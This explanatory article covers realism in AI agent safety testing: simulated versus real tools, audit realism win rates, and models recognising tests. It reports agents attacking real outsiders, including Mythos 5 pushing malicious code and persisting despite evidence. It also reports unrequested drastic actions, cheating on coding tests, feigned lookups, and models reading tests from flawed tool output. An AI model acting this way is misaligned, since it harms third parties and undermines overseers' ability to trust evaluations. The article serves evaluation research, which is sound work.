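In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines AI models for risks, was testing models' hacking skills with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project. The paper's follow-up experiments used only simulated tools.

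With simulated tools, a dangerous call harms nobody. But an agent that fails in a simulation might not fail with real tools, and one that recognizes the simulation may behave differently.

### Letting the agent act

What a model says it would do without tools is a poor guide to what it does with them. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) gave two small models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, the same prompts with and without working tools. The models refused as the rules required when they had no tools, but often broke the rules when they had them. Mistral 7B also did the reverse, describing forbidden strategies that it didn't carry out.

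Larger models show a similar gap. Järviniemi and colleagues put seven models into a simulated version of the July incident, partway through the attack. Six often continued the attack, although they said when asked separately that this would harm a real person. The result depended somewhat on the question, but three models still showed a clear gap when the researchers asked only whether the target was real.

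The simplest harmless substitute for a dangerous tool is a stub, a small program that accepts a call but doesn't carry it out. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026), which tests agents on risky third-party add-ons, uses stubs that return fixed responses and record what the agent tried to do. This works well for testing a single decision, such as whether to send a private file to an outside address, but in a test with many steps, the fixed responses soon stop matching what the agent has done.

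ToolEmu, an early safety test by Ruan and colleagues, uses a language model to emulate tools. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) lists ToolEmu among many safety benchmarks that lack real tools, and introduces one that has them.

### Safety tests with real software

In OpenAgentSafety, agents work in a sealed environment with a real file system, command line and browser, plus local copies of office websites such as GitLab. Language models still play the colleagues and customers. The benchmark has 356 tasks, some with a malicious user and some with a harmless request that the agent could carry out in an unsafe way. A script inspects the final files and databases, and GPT-4.1 checks each run for attempted unsafe actions.

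GPT-4.1, used as a grader, found unsafe behaviour in 49% of Claude Sonnet 4's runs and 73% of o3-mini's, counting only runs that reached the risky part of the task. The grading script instead rated o3-mini safer, with unsafe behaviour at 32% compared with 49% for Claude Sonnet 4. The script misses failed attempts and harmful messages, so the choice of grader can affect the results as much as the choice of tools.

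Between 35% and 49% of runs ended before the risk appeared, usually because the agent couldn't navigate a website, log in or use a tool correctly. DeepSeek-R1 acted unsafely in 63% of the runs that reached the risk, compared with 53% for GPT-5. But over all tasks, the rates work out at about 32% for DeepSeek-R1 and 34% for GPT-5, because DeepSeek-R1 failed early more often. More agents would probably reach the risky step in a simulator that rarely produces login or page errors, which could increase the number of unsafe runs even if the agents were no more inclined to misbehave.

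No published study appears to have run the same safety tasks with both real and simulated tools. Vijayvargiya and colleagues reasonably criticize earlier benchmarks for relying on simulated environments, but their results don't show how much difference real tools make.

### Redoing real work with simulated tools

The closest evidence comes from an OpenAI paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. The researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and have a new model write the next response. When the new model is a coding agent, it may need to read files, run commands or contact other services before it answers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

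Another language model therefore writes the tool results, with four kinds of help:

- the original conversation, so that an identical call can get an identical result;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run commands;
- a database of past calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

To test the simulator, Williams and colleagues used conversations from OpenAI employees' coding work. They showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending of the same conversation and asked which was real. A judge that can't tell them apart should pick the simulated ending about half the time. GPT-5.4 picked it 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the extra help and 49.5% when it had all of it. The researchers had tuned the simulator's instructions over eight rounds against a judge they were also improving, so a different judge might find flaws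 that this one missed.

They also had GPT-5.4 redo the last turn of work with simulated tools and compared its misbehaviour with that in real internal use. The simulated and real rates were similar across categories. This is encouraging, but each run began from a real history and the simulator had to produce believable results for only one turn, so the comparison is weaker evidence about tests in which a model invents a whole workplace.

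In a separate forecast for ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues underestimated "calculator hacking", in which a model does arithmetic in its browser tool but acts as though it had looked something up. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. Differences between the test environment and the real one seem to explain most of the error. The researchers mainly suspect the software that generated the responses, which they have since changed, so the case isn't clear evidence against simulated tools.

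### Flaws that give the simulation away

Petri is Anthropic's program for automated safety audits. According to Anthropic, an auditor model receives a short instruction, for example to test whether a coding agent cheats, and builds a scenario around it. The auditor creates the tools, plays the user and writes the result of each tool call. It can also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript.

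Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two reasons an agent may suspect it is being tested. One is the task, since few real users give an agent unusual authority along with contradictory goals. Removing that combination might remove the behaviour the audit is meant to test. The other is flaws in the environment, such as implausible users, obvious traps and tool results that contradict each other. Testers can fix these without changing the purpose of the audit.

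In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (2026), Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger examined why a judge model had correctly identified simulated coding sessions. The clues included a "too clean" appearance, artificial pressure and inconsistent tool results. Giving the auditor real codebases made the sessions look less clean but slightly increased the inconsistencies, probably because the auditor had to keep track of more details.

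Some data are hard for a language model to invent, such as a file's hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. An agent can recompute the hash to check it. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave their auditor small programs for calculating hashes and told it to go back and repair a result when the tested model noticed a mistake. GPT-6 Astra spotted a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, but it also reported errors that weren't there, in one case because it had miscounted the characters in a file's hash.

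Järviniemi and colleagues describe a case in which Opus 5 considered checking whether a website's security certificate was mathematically valid. A certificate written by a language model would probably fail this check, even if it looked realistic.

### How researchers measure realism

The easiest way to measure whether a model recognizes a test is to count how often the model's reasoning includes a statement that it may be in one. This gives a lower bound, because a model can recognize a test without writing that down. Researchers can also have a model rate a transcript's realism afterwards, but Kissane and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests.

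They prefer the realism win rate, which pairs an audit transcript with real ones:

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge picks the audit as more realistic ÷ all pairs.

As in OpenAI's comparison, a 50% win rate means that the judge can't tell which is which. In audits that asked an agent to pass an impossible software test, real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

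Everyday coding sessions are a poor match for an audit about sabotage, since a judge can pick the more dramatic transcript as the test. When Kissane and colleagues compared real conversations with each other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to judge those with harmful requests as less realistic. The win rate therefore partly measures how ordinary a scenario is. Adding real resources to an audit about an agent resisting shutdown left the win rate near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the resources raised it only to 19.3%. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* similarly found that more lifelike user messages in chat audits didn't make the whole conversation more convincing.

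*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate copy of the tested model to criticize the auditor's drafts before each step and choose the one that looks most like real use. The table compares standard Petri with this method. "Concerning behaviour" is a judge's overall score for misconduct.

| Tested model | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, refined audit | Concerning behaviour after refinement |
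|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

A second method, DISH, runs the tested model inside a real coding program such as Claude Code. On coding audits, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21% and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%. A large gap remained even when Ahlqvist and colleagues had the auditor recreate 50 ordinary coding tasks from real sessions. On these tasks, neither method alone reached a 20% win rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, so dramatic scenarios can't fully explain the gap.

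### Why realism can raise or lower failure rates

Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in the standard audits consisted of drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. Those audits combined written proof of wrongdoing with a blunt order to drop the matter and no human to turn to. The refined audits never combined these conditions, and in them GPT-5.5 raised its concerns with the people it was working for. The behaviour that the standard audits provoked may be rare in real use.

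Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse. It refused harmful requests when the less realistic standard audits stated them openly, but often complied when the refined audits placed the same harm inside routine work. The standard audits therefore missed this weakness.

Both changes could have causes other than the model recognizing a test. The refined audits were longer and subtler, so they put the models in different situations. GPT-5.5 had rarely mentioned being tested even in the standard audits. The refined audits also followed their instructions less closely, especially with GPT-5.5, although its concerning behaviour fell even in the audits that stayed on topic.

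More realistic tests can also make opportunities for misconduct easier to miss. The changes in Petri 2.0 cut signs of evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%, while rates of misconduct stayed broadly similar for most tested models. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but Anthropic's manual review suggested that some had overlooked opportunities that now came later and among more routine material, so a lower failure rate in such an audit may mean that the agent did not notice the opportunity.

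### Recognizing a simulation and recognizing a test

Suppose a safety test gives an airline's AI agent the chance to find a customer a seat by cancelling another passenger's booking, and the simulated airline system returns a booking code in an impossible format. The agent might conclude that the other passenger doesn't exist and cancel the booking, though it wouldn't do so in a live system. Or it might conclude that someone is grading its conduct and leave the booking alone, though it would cancel it in real use.

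Järviniemi and colleagues call the first kind of recognition simulation awareness and the second evaluation awareness. Simulation awareness could make a test overestimate misconduct, while evaluation awareness could make it underestimate misconduct. They looked for both in 100 simulated hacking exercises whose rules forbade attacking outsiders.

In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24%, and the other six models in fewer than 10%. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 32% of runs. Mythos 5 did so in 60%, although it seldom called its tool results fabricated. Simulation awareness therefore can't be the only cause of such behaviour.

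Souly and colleagues think it may have driven some of GPT-6 Astra's actions, but the model still responded to clearer rules. In the ten scenarios that had most often led the model to misbehave, 26 of 50 runs included unsanctioned actions. Adding one sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope reduced this to 4 of 49. The tools were simulated both with and without the added sentence.

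Models identify tests much less often when the setting comes from real work. Williams and colleagues had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or genuine use. It labelled 5.1% of responses to replayed ChatGPT conversations as tests, about the same as the 5.4% for real conversations. It labelled 99–100% of traditional evaluations as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

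Tests that involve longer work with tools seem harder to disguise as real use. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), describes 54,218 internal coding tasks that the company replayed with simulated tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The simulated endings won 42.6% of comparisons with real ones.

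### Whether recognition changes the agent's actions

A model may mention a test without acting any differently. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the others. The difference suggests that suspicion makes it more careful, but the more obvious hazards may also have looked more like tests. In one episode, a model noted that it was in a simulated evaluation where refusal might be the correct answer. It poured the liquid after deciding that the testers probably wanted it to.

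Experiments that change a model's reasoning give better evidence of cause. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being evaluated changed how often a model took covert actions. Such thoughts can therefore affect behaviour, though the effect's size may vary widely between models and tasks.

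OpenAI ran a simpler check on its replayed coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. After OpenAI removed every task in which either model had voiced awareness, GPT-6 Astra had about 57% fewer. Voiced awareness therefore doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's better result, though unspoken awareness still could.

Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated when its coding audits became more realistic. But the judge could still identify most of those audits, so the experiment doesn't show what the model would do if it were convinced the work was real.

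Järviniemi and colleagues tested the effect of such evidence on Mythos 5. They added as many as 16 statements to the summary of its earlier work, indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more statements they added, the more often Mythos 5 correctly answered, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But its attack rate didn't change, and it continued in every run that included all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

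During the July incident, Mythos 5 had wrongly described its real target as simulated. It gave similarly weak reasons in the later experiments, including that the date was 2026. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count misconduct as important evidence even when the model says nothing is real. This makes sense for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, because the model may make the same claim in real use. However, GPT-6 Astra's 32% is not an estimate of how often the model would attack someone on the open internet.

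Low rates of misbehavior also call for caution. Anthropic's newer models misbehaved much less than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercises. Mythos 5.1 delivered malicious code in 0.3% of runs, and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests.
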